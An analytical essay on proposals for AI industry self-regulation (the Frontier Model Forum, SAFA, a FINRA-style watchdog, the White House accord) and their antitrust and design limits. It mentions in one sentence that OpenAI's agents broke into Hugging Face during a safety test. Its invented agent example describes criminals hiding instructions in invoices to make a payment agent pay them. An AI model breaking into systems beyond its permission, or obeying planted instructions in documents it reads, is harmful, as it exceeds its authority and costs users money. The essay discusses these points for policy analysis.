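The leading American developers already had a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), but it is meant to share knowledge, not check its members' figures. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a second body that might do more, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They had first wanted government backing for it, but Elon Musk and the heads of Meta and Nvidia had lobbied against that.

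### What the Frontier Model Forum asks of its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023, and Amazon and Meta had joined by 2025. The FMF's *Membership* lists the requirements for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, acknowledge publicly that they pose risks, publish guidelines for reducing those risks and support outside research. It also needs a safety review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", and it must take part in the FMF's workshops and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

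A company can meet these conditions without giving up a product, because it needs a process that could delay a model, even if the process never does. Anthropic's safety policy would still qualify after February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause. The criteria also don't mention members' customers, lines of business or political positions, so Meta could campaign against an AI regulator without breaching them. They include no penalty for a member that stops meeting them.

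A member that left would lose mostly information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement, signed by the members in March 2025, to warn one another about three kinds of problem. The first is flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is attempts to break into models or tamper with them. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at designing biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

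The Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak warnings are a selective incentive because only members receive them. They are useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. But membership has never required companies to resist much temptation, since sharing a warning doesn't stop anyone from selling a product. The Forum's survival, like that of the early chemical code, is therefore poor evidence that AI developers would stay in a body that could delay a product.

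### Hassabis proposes a FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a more demanding plan on 14 July 2026 for an American-led body, modelled on the brokers' self-regulator FINRA, to test the most powerful models before release. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days ahead, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would look for dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity risks, and test whether users could get round a model's safeguards. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* reports that the plan covered American and foreign models, including those anyone can download. If the tests found major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

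Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from the industry, because the body would need expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. He hoped it would be running before the end of the year.

Two other company heads wanted something different. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an American-led international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three wanted the rules to apply only to the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

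The body Hassabis proposed would have been the easiest for a company with a profitable new model to defy, because membership would at first be voluntary, unlike at FINRA. Hassabis thought that voluntary reviews could later become a requirement for selling a model, but until then any developer could skip them.

Each review also takes time. If testing takes the full 30 days and the company cannot use that time for anything else, a member would reach the market a month later than a rival outside the body with every model it released. Because leads among the American companies are only a few months, that would be a serious and lasting disadvantage. The disadvantage would be much smaller if the body tested each model while the company was still running its own checks.

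### The White House order stalls

The government seemed interested at first. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes the proposed body as an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering developers of the most advanced models. By the end of August the order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

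Accounts of the cause differ. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, blames open opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relies on the same reporting but says that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

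A third version gives the companies too much credit. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026), an article on an investors' website, reports that Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk each called the White House in the week before 17 September, and that the proposed federal body then "quietly disappeared". The order had stalled at least a week earlier, so those calls cannot have stopped it, although they may have kept it from being revived. Zuckerberg had probably intervened before then, since *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report on 4 September that he had telephoned President Trump about the regulator.

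The accounts fit together if the administration was already divided. Senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), while the president dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". With such a division, objections from a few powerful executives could be enough to stop an order that other officials wanted. As Constantin's title points out, industry would have run the body under either option being considered, so the executives were resisting a regulator that their own industry would have staffed and paid for.

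### What the opponents argued, and what they sell

Huang objected to the warnings behind the proposal, telling a conference on 14 September that the idea that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science" and that such predictions were irresponsible (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train their models, so a body that could coordinate a slowdown would threaten its orders. Much of Hassabis's case also holds even if Huang is right about extinction. The body would have tested for cybersecurity risks, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face during a safety test, which is reason enough to want an outsider to investigate.

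Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Review before release burdens Meta more than a company that keeps its models on its own servers, because a cautious reviewer would have reason to apply a stricter test to weights that nobody can recall. Like the other two companies, Meta had also committed large sums to data centres, which earn less if models have to wait for permission.

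Musk's position is less clear. His AI company xAI had become part of SpaceX and was competing directly with the three developers behind the plan. Yet when Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Musk supported him, as did Altman and Hassabis. According to Duprey, Musk also called the White House at about the same time to oppose regulation. He may have wanted everyone to slow down but distrusted a regulator that his rivals had helped to design, though this is a guess.

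Another critic, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but disputed who would write them, who could take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere is much smaller than those laboratories and competes with them for business customers, so it would gain from avoiding their rules.

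His concern is still reasonable, because testing has a fixed cost. A full review costing $5 million (an invented figure) would take 0.05 per cent of yearly revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns $50 million. People in the industry told The Information that they had a similar worry about SAFA, particularly for developers of downloadable models. Allied Tube, an American antitrust case discussed below, shows that established companies sometimes use a safety standard to shut out a new product.

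A more general argument against any new body is that liability and competition already make companies careful. A developer whose model causes harm can expect lawsuits and may lose customers. These pressures work best when the victims are customers, can identify the cause and suffer losses the company can afford to cover. They work badly for the dangers Hassabis had in mind. Someone who falls ill in an attack planned with an AI model probably never chose that model, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

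The supporters' position also suited their businesses. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already ran extensive safety tests, so a common standard would cost them relatively little and might force their competitors to catch up. OpenAI also asked for more than self-regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's head of global affairs called on 9 September for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and promised to support state laws until Congress acted. A company that only wanted to hold off legislation would be unlikely to lobby for it, although a large company can also hope that a mandatory rule will resemble its own practice.

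### The companies go ahead without the government

After the order stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything further, according to 李. The three companies were already talking, and The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their discussions began before Amodei's public call on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea.

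On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the tentative name and the main change of plan. SAFA would start without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李's summary lists four tasks:

- supporting tests of models by outside parties before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
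- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- certifying independent auditors and the organisations they work for.

Certifying auditors may matter most in practice. A company that promises an outside review of its safety framework currently picks the reviewer itself. If SAFA decided who counted as qualified, a company would find it harder to hire someone lenient. The gain would depend on whether SAFA was willing to refuse an auditor its founders liked.

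The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already runs some of these tests. Some members thought the center lacked the resources to keep up and wanted SAFA to add tests of its own, but nobody had worked out how to divide the testing.

The group had also drawn up names for chief executive, chair and scientific advisers, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. A politically mixed leadership would help SAFA survive a change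 of government, and advisers like Barnes would give it technical credibility. Appointing Christiano would also give a board member of the foundation that controls OpenAI, one of SAFA's founders, a role in the body that sets OpenAI's rules.

In early December there was still no sign of a launch. That was within the founders' timetable, but in July Hassabis had hoped to have a body working by the end of the year.

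### What the plan left open

Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers against a company that ignored it "have not been set out". Unlike FINRA, SAFA would have no law behind it. It could withdraw a certificate or publish a finding, but the effect would depend on whether customers, insurers or governments cared. A founding member could also resign, and no report mentions a fee for doing so.

Membership was undecided as well. Meta and many developers of downloadable models were expected to fall outside the first round of evaluations, though SAFA might bring them in if their models became capable enough. This partly answers the charge that SAFA is a cartel, since its rules would at first burden mainly the founders. But a founder that delayed a model for testing could lose customers to Meta. It could then cite Meta when asking for a looser rule, using the wording of the competitor clauses already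 in several companies' safety policies.

SAFA would also have to define a "frontier model", and there are problems with both a threshold that rises with the best model and a fixed one. Suppose that the best model scores 100 on a capability test in January and 150 in July, and that a developer of downloadable models is six months behind. If SAFA reviews any model that scores at least 90 per cent of the best score, the threshold in July is 135. The downloadable model scores 100 and escapes review, although it is as capable as the model that SAFA reviewed in January and nobody can recall it once it is released. If the threshold stays fixed at 90, SAFA reviews the downloadable model. But as the technology spreads, more small companies and universities will pass 90 each year, and Gomez's complaint will become stronger.

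The reported tasks concern models, whereas FINRA's prior approval applies to lines of business. A company might therefore have nothing to submit if it built a risky new service on a model that had already passed its tests. The reported tasks also do not cover contracts such as the Pentagon's, which caused the sharpest dispute among the same companies that year.

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. A person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve anything. The FMF's history gives this some support, since three of its members evidently thought they needed another body only three years after its founding. They may also have wanted one in which Meta had no say, although none of them has said so.

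### The White House accord and other alternatives

Zuckerberg soon offered an alternative. He sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president in late September, and their conversation led to the idea of an industry pledge. Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Huang helped gather support, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). On 29 September, five days after the report on SAFA, Trump published the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

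The accord calls for developers to adopt four layers of safety controls. Its terms include internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. It sets no penalties or timetable. Basu (2026) sums up the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

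*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text. The table compares the three arrangements, using the FMF's 2025 member list.

| Company | FMF member | Planning SAFA | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
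| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |

Only the three planners of SAFA appear in every column. Nvidia and xAI, which had not joined the FMF, joined the accord, probably because it required so little of them. The accord does not rule out SAFA and could help it, because companies that have promised independent audits will need auditors, and SAFA plans to certify auditors. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on.

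The accord could also take away the pressure for stronger measures, as modest environmental programmes did in the experiments. Without Microsoft and Amazon, though, it is less reassuring and so less effective at holding off a law. The accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

On 1 December the Long-Term Stock Exchange announced that it had asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards. Independent examiners would check companies' risk policies and safeguards every year, and the public would see reports on them, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Exchanges are self-regulatory organisations under the same law as FINRA, so approval would give the standards the federal supervision that SAFA lacks. But a company can list its shares on another exchange, much as Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette could threaten in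 1969 to take its trades away from New York.

### The antitrust limit

Any joint safety rule also has to comply with antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

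The subscribers' lawsuit looks weak because American courts require evidence that competitors actually agreed, and several executives endorsing the same idea in public is poor evidence of that. SAFA would give the subscribers that evidence, because it would have founders, written rules and minutes. A court would then have to decide whether those rules restrict competition unreasonably.

Amodei and Altman may both be right, because they may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Warning a competitor about a jailbreak carries little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and the FMF's agreement covers much the same kind of sharing. Common testing methods and incident forms are also fairly safe if each company decides for itself when to release a model.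 An agreement to delay releases is much riskier, because it reduces what customers can buy.

Good intentions would not protect an agreement among AI developers to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected a defence based on the assumption "that competition itself is unreasonable". Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could reply that their agreement concerned product safety, not prices, but they would be taking a large risk, because companies that lose such cases pay three times the damage they caused.

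Other cases bear on how SAFA would have to treat outsiders. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a manufacturer wanted an influential electrical code to approve plastic conduit, the piping that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the new product, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust liability. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court ruled against the exchange, which had made its members cut their private wires to a Dallas broker without giving him a reason or a hearing. A careful SAFA would therefore publish objective criteria, let outsiders help write them, and give a rejected developer or auditor reasons and an appeal, which would also be the best answer to Gomez.

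In a third case, *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the exchange escaped liability for its fixed commissions, although an agreement among competitors on price is normally a clear antitrust violation. The Supreme Court upheld the commissions because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. SAFA's founders have given up government supervision, so SAFA would have neither this protection nor FINRA's compulsory membership. SAFA would most need the protection to coordinate a slowdown, which is the function in Hassabis's plan that would do most to restrain a race.

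Lawyers have shown little support for Amodei's waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense because competitors could use a broad exemption to agree on much more than safety. But guidance binds only the agencies that issue it. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not plan to sue, as it told the cigarette makers in 1964, but that would not have stopped the subscribers who sued in September. Companies are free, though, to lobby together for a law requiring each of them to test its models or wait before release. Such a law would remove the need for an agreement among themselves.

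## What the cases share, where they differ, and which designs hold

The table compares the main cases. Its second column shows what opened the new business or, if there was no new product, what started the dispute.

| Coalition and member | What opened the business or started the dispute | Member's weight | Legal backstop | Exit cost | What became of the rule and the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
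| Cigarette code; Lorillard, 1966 | The FTC allowed tar figures | Smaller than the two leaders | None after resignation | None in the code | Limits on tar claims gave way; the other rules stood for a time |
| New York Stock Exchange; DLJ, 1969 | Brokers needed capital for large trades | One fast-growing firm | SEC oversight, but brokers could trade elsewhere | Commissions on every trade | The exchange changed the rule and kept the firm |
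| INPO, nuclear operators | No new product | Nobody left | Compulsory accident insurance | Insurance, and perhaps the plant | Both held |
| Responsible Care, chemicals | No new product | Few left | None | Little | Both lasted, but the code demanded little |
| Do Not Track; Microsoft, 2012 | Microsoft switched the signal on by default | Up to 43% of US browsers | None | None | Advertisers left and the standard failed |
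| Internet Association; Microsoft, 2021 | Antitrust bills that spared Microsoft | At most a tenth of income | None | Little | The association closed |
| EU disinformation code; Twitter, 2023 | A new owner | A major platform | Digital Services Act | Proving compliance another way | The code survived; platforms later cut their commitments |
| NetChoice; Snap, 2024 | A child safety bill | One of many members | None | Snap stayed | The position stood, with members openly against it |
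| American Gaming Association; DraftKings and FanDuel, 2025 | The CFTC let sports contracts trade | About 8% of industry revenue | State licences, seldom used against them | Small | The members left and the position hardened |
| Problem gambling council; MGM, 2026 | The council admitted Kalshi | A top-level funder | None | None known | The council stayed neutral and lost members |
| AI safety frameworks, 2025–2026 | Competition between developers | Nobody left | European and Californian law, in part | Little | Several companies loosened their promises |

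In eight of these rows, a member left, threatened to leave or openly opposed the common position. Members left to sell a new kind of product in only two of them, Lorillard's and the online betting companies'. Among the others, DLJ wanted to raise money, Microsoft changed a setting in an existing browser, and MGM objected to another company's product.

### How often a regulator opened the way

A regulator had acted first in both of the clear cases, the FTC on tar figures and the CFTC on sports contracts.

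Comparing True and Barclay cigarettes gives a rough idea of how much the regulator matters. Both had filters that cut tar more when a machine smoked the cigarette than when a person did. The FTC had just allowed companies to publish tar figures when Lorillard launched True, and the industry's limits on them broke down. In 1983 the FTC won an injunction over Barclay, and the voluntary agreement on tar figures survived. The comparison is loose because the complaint against Barclay was that its figure was wrong, not that the company had published one.

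In the counterexample, DLJ, no regulator had changed its policy, and the exchange gave way because many other members also needed capital. A coalition's rule can therefore fail without a regulator's permission, but a coalition whose rule copies a regulator's policy should expect trouble when that policy changes.

### Members with different assets

Casino owners and online betting companies valued state licensing differently because the casino owners' main assets were buildings and the betting companies' were customer lists. Cigarette makers were similarly divided over tar levels, which Lorillard wanted to advertise and the market leaders did not want to mention.

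But assets don't predict every decision. The online bookmaker bet365 stayed in the gaming association, and American Tobacco, which had kept out of the tar derby, published tar figures five weeks after Lorillard resigned. NextEra's wind farms gave it a reason to leave the nuclear industry's lobbying body but not INPO, whose rules cover only reactors. A difference in members' assets seems to matter mainly when the coalition's common position affects those assets. A coalition with a narrow purpose has fewer such conflicts, although NextEra also had its insurance to consider when it stayed in INPO.

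The size of a departing member poorly predicts what happens to the coalition. The Internet Association closed after losing at most a tenth of its income, while the gaming association became more united after losing companies with a similar share of its industry's revenue.

### Losing the member, the rule or a clear position

A coalition in this situation can lose the member, give up the rule, or keep both but no longer have a clear position. The gaming association was ready to vote on the status of the two members, and they resigned. The New York Stock Exchange had months of warning and a procedure for amending its constitution, so it gave up the rule. NetChoice tells lawmakers that it does not speak for every member, so Snap could stay while supporting a bill that NetChoice opposed.

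The cases seem to differ in whether the body has to decide a disputed question. An exchange must either admit a publicly owned firm or refuse it, whereas a lobbying group can leave a subject alone. But the Internet Association could avoid competition law for only nine years before the subject became too important to ignore. The AI safety frameworks show that a rule can also be lost more slowly. No company had to leave, because each could rewrite its own framework.

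### Other causes, and the coalitions that are missing

Changes of owner, political pressure and laws that burden competitors unequally explain several cases better than new products do. Twitter left the European code under a new owner while selling largely the same product. Pressure from Congress, not from the other members, seems to have driven TikTok out of NetChoice. Microsoft lost interest in a joint defence when the antitrust bills spared Windows. A rule about new lines of business would not have prevented any of these.

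The list is also biased, since most of the cases were chosen because something broke. Companies seldom announce that they have shelved a forbidden product, and reporters don't cover members that quietly amend their code. INPO and Responsible Care partly correct for this, but neither faced a new product that its rules forbade. The cases can therefore show how a break unfolds, but not how often a new product causes one.

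### What the record of cartels adds

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compares nine samples of between 23 and 1,348 cartels. Average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the samples. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while others lasted for decades. Durations varied similarly in a newer study, *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?*, which covers 120 cartels that Brazil's competition authority punished between 1999 and 2022. They lasted four years on average, about a fifth ended within three months, and the longest ran for around twenty years.

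These samples have their own selection problem. Many of the cartels are included because prosecutors caught them, and nobody knows whether the ones that escaped were similar. Levenstein and Suslow also examined detailed studies of 19 industries, covering 50 cartel episodes. The average duration was 14 years and the median was six, and they suspect that scholars prefer industries with a long or eventful history.

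Cheating ended fewer than a tenth of the episodes in the 19 industries, although economists have often assumed that cartels fail because members cheat in secret. Entry by outsiders ended just over a third, and disputes over the terms of the bargain ended about a quarter. The figures differ in four samples of international cartels, partly because those samples combine cheating with disagreement. Together, these two causes ended between 24 and 59 per cent of the cartels, and new entrants or substitute products ended between 16 and 41 per cent.

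Technological change was decisive for only four of the 54 cartels in one of the samples (rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate). This is a reason to doubt that new products break most coalitions. However, researchers may have counted some new products as entry if an outsider introduced them, or as disagreement if a member did.

Three of the findings apply to self-regulation:

- Outsiders matter. Kalshi had sold sports contracts for ten months before the online betting companies left their association, so the coalition first faced competition from a company it did not include. Several new reactor companies similarly operate outside INPO, and Meta was expected to fall outside SAFA's first evaluations.
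- Agreements need a way to change. British cartels before the Second World War rarely renewed an agreement without substantially altering its organisation or penalties. American sugar refiners met weekly to settle questions that their agreement had left open. The New York Stock Exchange adjusted in a similar way, whereas Meyner, who administered the cigarette code, refused to follow the FTC, and the second-largest manufacturer defied him within weeks.
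- Impatience is dangerous. Levenstein and Suslow, in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied more than 500 price-fixing cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high. The stay-or-leave condition implies the same, because a higher interest rate lowers δ.

Cartel durations can't be used to predict how long safety codes will last, because many cartels end when the authorities find them, and prosecutors don't pursue safety codes. A coalition that lasts also isn't necessarily effective. Some cartels existed on paper for years with hardly any effect on prices, and Responsible Care similarly lasted with little effect.

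### Compulsory membership

The best evidence for legal compulsion comes from the two browser signals, which work almost identically. Advertisers abandoned Do Not Track when too many people used it, but they cannot abandon Global Privacy Control where state law requires them to obey it. The two signals are easier to compare than any two industries, although the law makes companies follow a rule, not join a self-regulatory body.

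FINRA's record supports the same conclusion, since a broker with customers must belong to it or close. Cartels with government support have also done well. Among the nine samples, Japanese export cartels lasted longest, ten years on average, which Levenstein and Suslow attribute partly to the state's active support.

When membership is compulsory, members cannot get rid of a bad rule by threatening to leave. DLJ could threaten to leave the exchange, and the exchange gave up a restriction that kept its members short of capital. A broker with the same complaint about FINRA can only lobby, sue or close. If established companies gain control of a compulsory body, newcomers cannot escape it either.

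Successful cartels have often used the state to keep rivals out. Levenstein and Suslow mention regulations in the salt industry, export tariffs on potash and anti-dumping protection for citric acid. A law that requires every firm to join an industry body could serve the same purpose.

Companies can also gain control through funding. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded AI evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies whose debt they rated. They propose using only money from outside the AI industry to pay for writing safety specifications, while letting companies fund shared testing equipment. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would need outside funding every year.

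Others doubt that an industry body should have the main role. In an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other non-profits asked Senate leaders for binding government standards, writing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Twitter's departure from the European code supports their view, because the duties that still bound the company came from a statute.

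### Prior approval of new business

No case here shows prior approval preventing a break-up, and such evidence would be hard to find, because a company that drops its plan after a refusal leaves little record of it. The argument for prior approval is that the other members can respond before one of them leaves. The stock exchange had time to respond to DLJ's plan, whereas the cigarette companies had nothing left to negotiate once Lorillard had resigned.

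FINRA's Rule 1017 also puts the burden of proof on the firm. A broker that wants to remove a restriction from its membership agreement must show that the circumstances behind the restriction have changed, and the restriction stays in force while staff decide.

Approval takes months, and the wait favours companies that already have permission. In a voluntary body that members can leave freely, the wait also gives a member a reason to resign just when its new product is worth most. Prior approval therefore depends on compulsory membership, or on consequences for leaving as serious as those INPO's members face.

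### Scope defined by risk

Rules that name a product become obsolete when somebody sells the same thing in another form, as prediction markets did by selling bets on football games as contracts. A rule based on what the customer could lose would treat the bet and the contract alike.

Some regulators already do this in part. Rule 1017's capital trigger applies whatever the broker's new activity is. Even if its business does not change, a firm must also consult FINRA before it takes on an owner or salesperson who, in the past five years, had a criminal matter end against them or had two or more of certain other disciplinary or legal problems. The European platform law covers "systemic risks" and still applied when Twitter changed its moderation policies.

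For four decades, the tar figure from cigarette testing machines was treated as a measure of danger. A rule based on risk is only as good as its measurement, and a company that uses the measurement to sell its product will learn to improve the number without necessarily reducing the risk. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Net capital works better as a trigger because auditors can check it against a firm's accounts.

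Risk-based rules also give the regulator more discretion and companies less certainty. FINRA (2020) acknowledges that, even with a list of triggers, some planned changes may not clearly fall under its rule. A large company can pay lawyers to settle the question, while a small one may drop the product or risk breaking the rule.

### Penalties short of expulsion

Expulsion is a poor threat. It hurts a member no more than resigning would, so it did not deter DraftKings or FanDuel. Where expulsion would destroy the company, as at FINRA, the courts have required a slow process. A body that can impose smaller penalties can respond to a breach and still keep the member.

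The evidence from cartels is mixed on whether punishing members helps a coalition last. In one of Suslow's samples, cartels that had agreed on penalties for their own members lasted longer. Graphite electrode makers, for example, agreed that a company that sold too much might have to give up sales elsewhere. But Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that retaliation for suspected cheating made collapse more likely, and concluded that "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Both results could hold if penalties agreed beforehand settle disputes and retaliation escalates them. Retaliation may also be only a symptom of a cartel that was already failing.

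Penalties need something to stop members from leaving to avoid them, and the cigarette code had nothing like that behind its $100,000 fines. INPO's grades have more effect because they change insurance premiums, but even they did not get Peach Bottom to fix its problems until the NRC closed the plant.

If a penalty is too small, members can treat it as a business expense unless the self-regulatory body can also stop the business, as FINRA can. A broker earning $1 million a month from an unapproved product would recover a $15,000 fine in about half a day. If competitors decide the penalties, they may be harshest on a rival with a better product, so independent adjudicators are worth paying for.

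### Agreed neutrality

Neutrality kept the gaming association together in 2014 but failed at the problem gambling council, which had to accept or refuse Kalshi's money.

A coalition that stays neutral on a disputed product loses its common voice on the subject that matters most to some members. Neutrality also favors companies that already sell the product, because they can continue to do so. A safety body that takes no position on whether a product is dangerous therefore in effect permits it.

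INPO uses neutrality better. It may not lobby, and its members' political quarrels stay out of its inspections. An AI safety body could also stay out of antitrust policy or military contracts and still be strict about testing. Some members would then object that it was ignoring the most important questions, and in the case of the Pentagon's contracts that objection would be reasonable.

### A test case: an agent that handles money

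In an invented example, Company A belongs to an AI safety body with two rivals, B and C. It launches an agent that pays its users' bills and moves their savings between accounts. Five million people pay $20 a month for it, which brings in $1.2 billion a year. The agent's model has passed all the body's tests, which measure skill at weapons design and cyberattacks.

Criminals then learn to hide instructions in invoices that make the agent pay them. One user in 500 loses $3,000 in a year, a total of $30 million. A could prevent most of this by making users confirm every new payee, but it expects the extra step to drive away a tenth of its subscribers and cost it $120 million a year. Refunding every victim would be cheaper.

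A larger danger is that many agents may react to the same news in the same way. If a false rumour about a bank led a fifth of them to move $5,000 each, $5 billion would leave the bank in a day.

#### Under a voluntary forum

In a body like the Frontier Model Forum, A has broken no rule, because the membership criteria do not cover lines of business. The forum's agreement to share warnings probably applies to the invoice trick, since the trick gets around a model's safeguards. B and C would benefit by learning how to defend their own products.

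But the forum could not require anyone to add the confirmation step. B and C would probably launch similar agents without it, since a company that added it alone would lose customers. Nobody would resign, and the forum would survive because it had required nothing of its members. Users would have to rely on consumer and payments law.

#### Under SAFA as reported

The tests SAFA plans to support apply to models, so the agent could go on sale without review. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed somewhat wider checks, including tests of whether agents try to get round safeguards or deceive people. A's agent would probably pass them, because the agent is the one being deceived. His plan would also exempt models below the frontier, so A could avoid review by running the agent on a smaller model.

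SAFA would be more likely to hear of the problem through its planned rules on incident reports, if those rules count fraud against users as a safety incident. It could then propose a standard requiring confirmation of new payees. The cost to A and the value of membership both recur every year, so A would stay only if membership were worth at least $120 million a year to it. The cost could be higher with Meta outside SAFA, because A's customers could switch to an agent without the extra step.

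B and C have no agent at first, so they would lose nothing by voting for the rule. A could object that its competitors were using a safety standard against its product, as the steel conduit makers used one against a rival product in *Allied Tube*. SAFA might lose A, drop the standard or publish it as advice. Advice seems most likely, because it would require nothing of the members, and Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers are still undefined.

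The founders could reduce this problem by agreeing early that any service which spends users' money counts as a new release and needs its own review. Companies accept such a rule most easily before any of them earns money from the product.

#### Under a law like FINRA's

Suppose instead that Congress required every frontier developer to join a supervised body with a rule like 1017. A would have to apply before launch if the agent were a material change in its business. Because nobody foresaw the product, it would not be on the list of examples, and the answer would depend on how the staff read an open-ended definition. A trigger based on risk, such as "the product can move customers' money", would settle the question.

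If the review took four months, as in the earlier broker example, A would postpone up to $400 million in sales, so it would have a strong reason to argue that the change was not material. But if A launched without approval, it could lose the right to sell any frontier model in the United States, which is worth far more than the agent.

The staff could approve the agent on condition that users confirm new payees, and apply the same condition to B, C and Meta. This would cost A less than the $120 million it feared, because some of the customers it expected to lose would have left for rivals that didn't require confirmation. The condition would also stay in force until the staff removed it, so it would still apply as developers constantly updated their agents. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a one-time certificate fails for systems that keep changing.

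The delay would be hardest on small companies. A start-up with a payroll of $500,000 a month would spend $2 million while it waited and might run out of money, whereas the delay would barely affect A. Customers who would have benefited from the agent would also have to wait. The condition on payees would not prevent five million agents from moving savings at once, so the staff would have to anticipate that risk separately.
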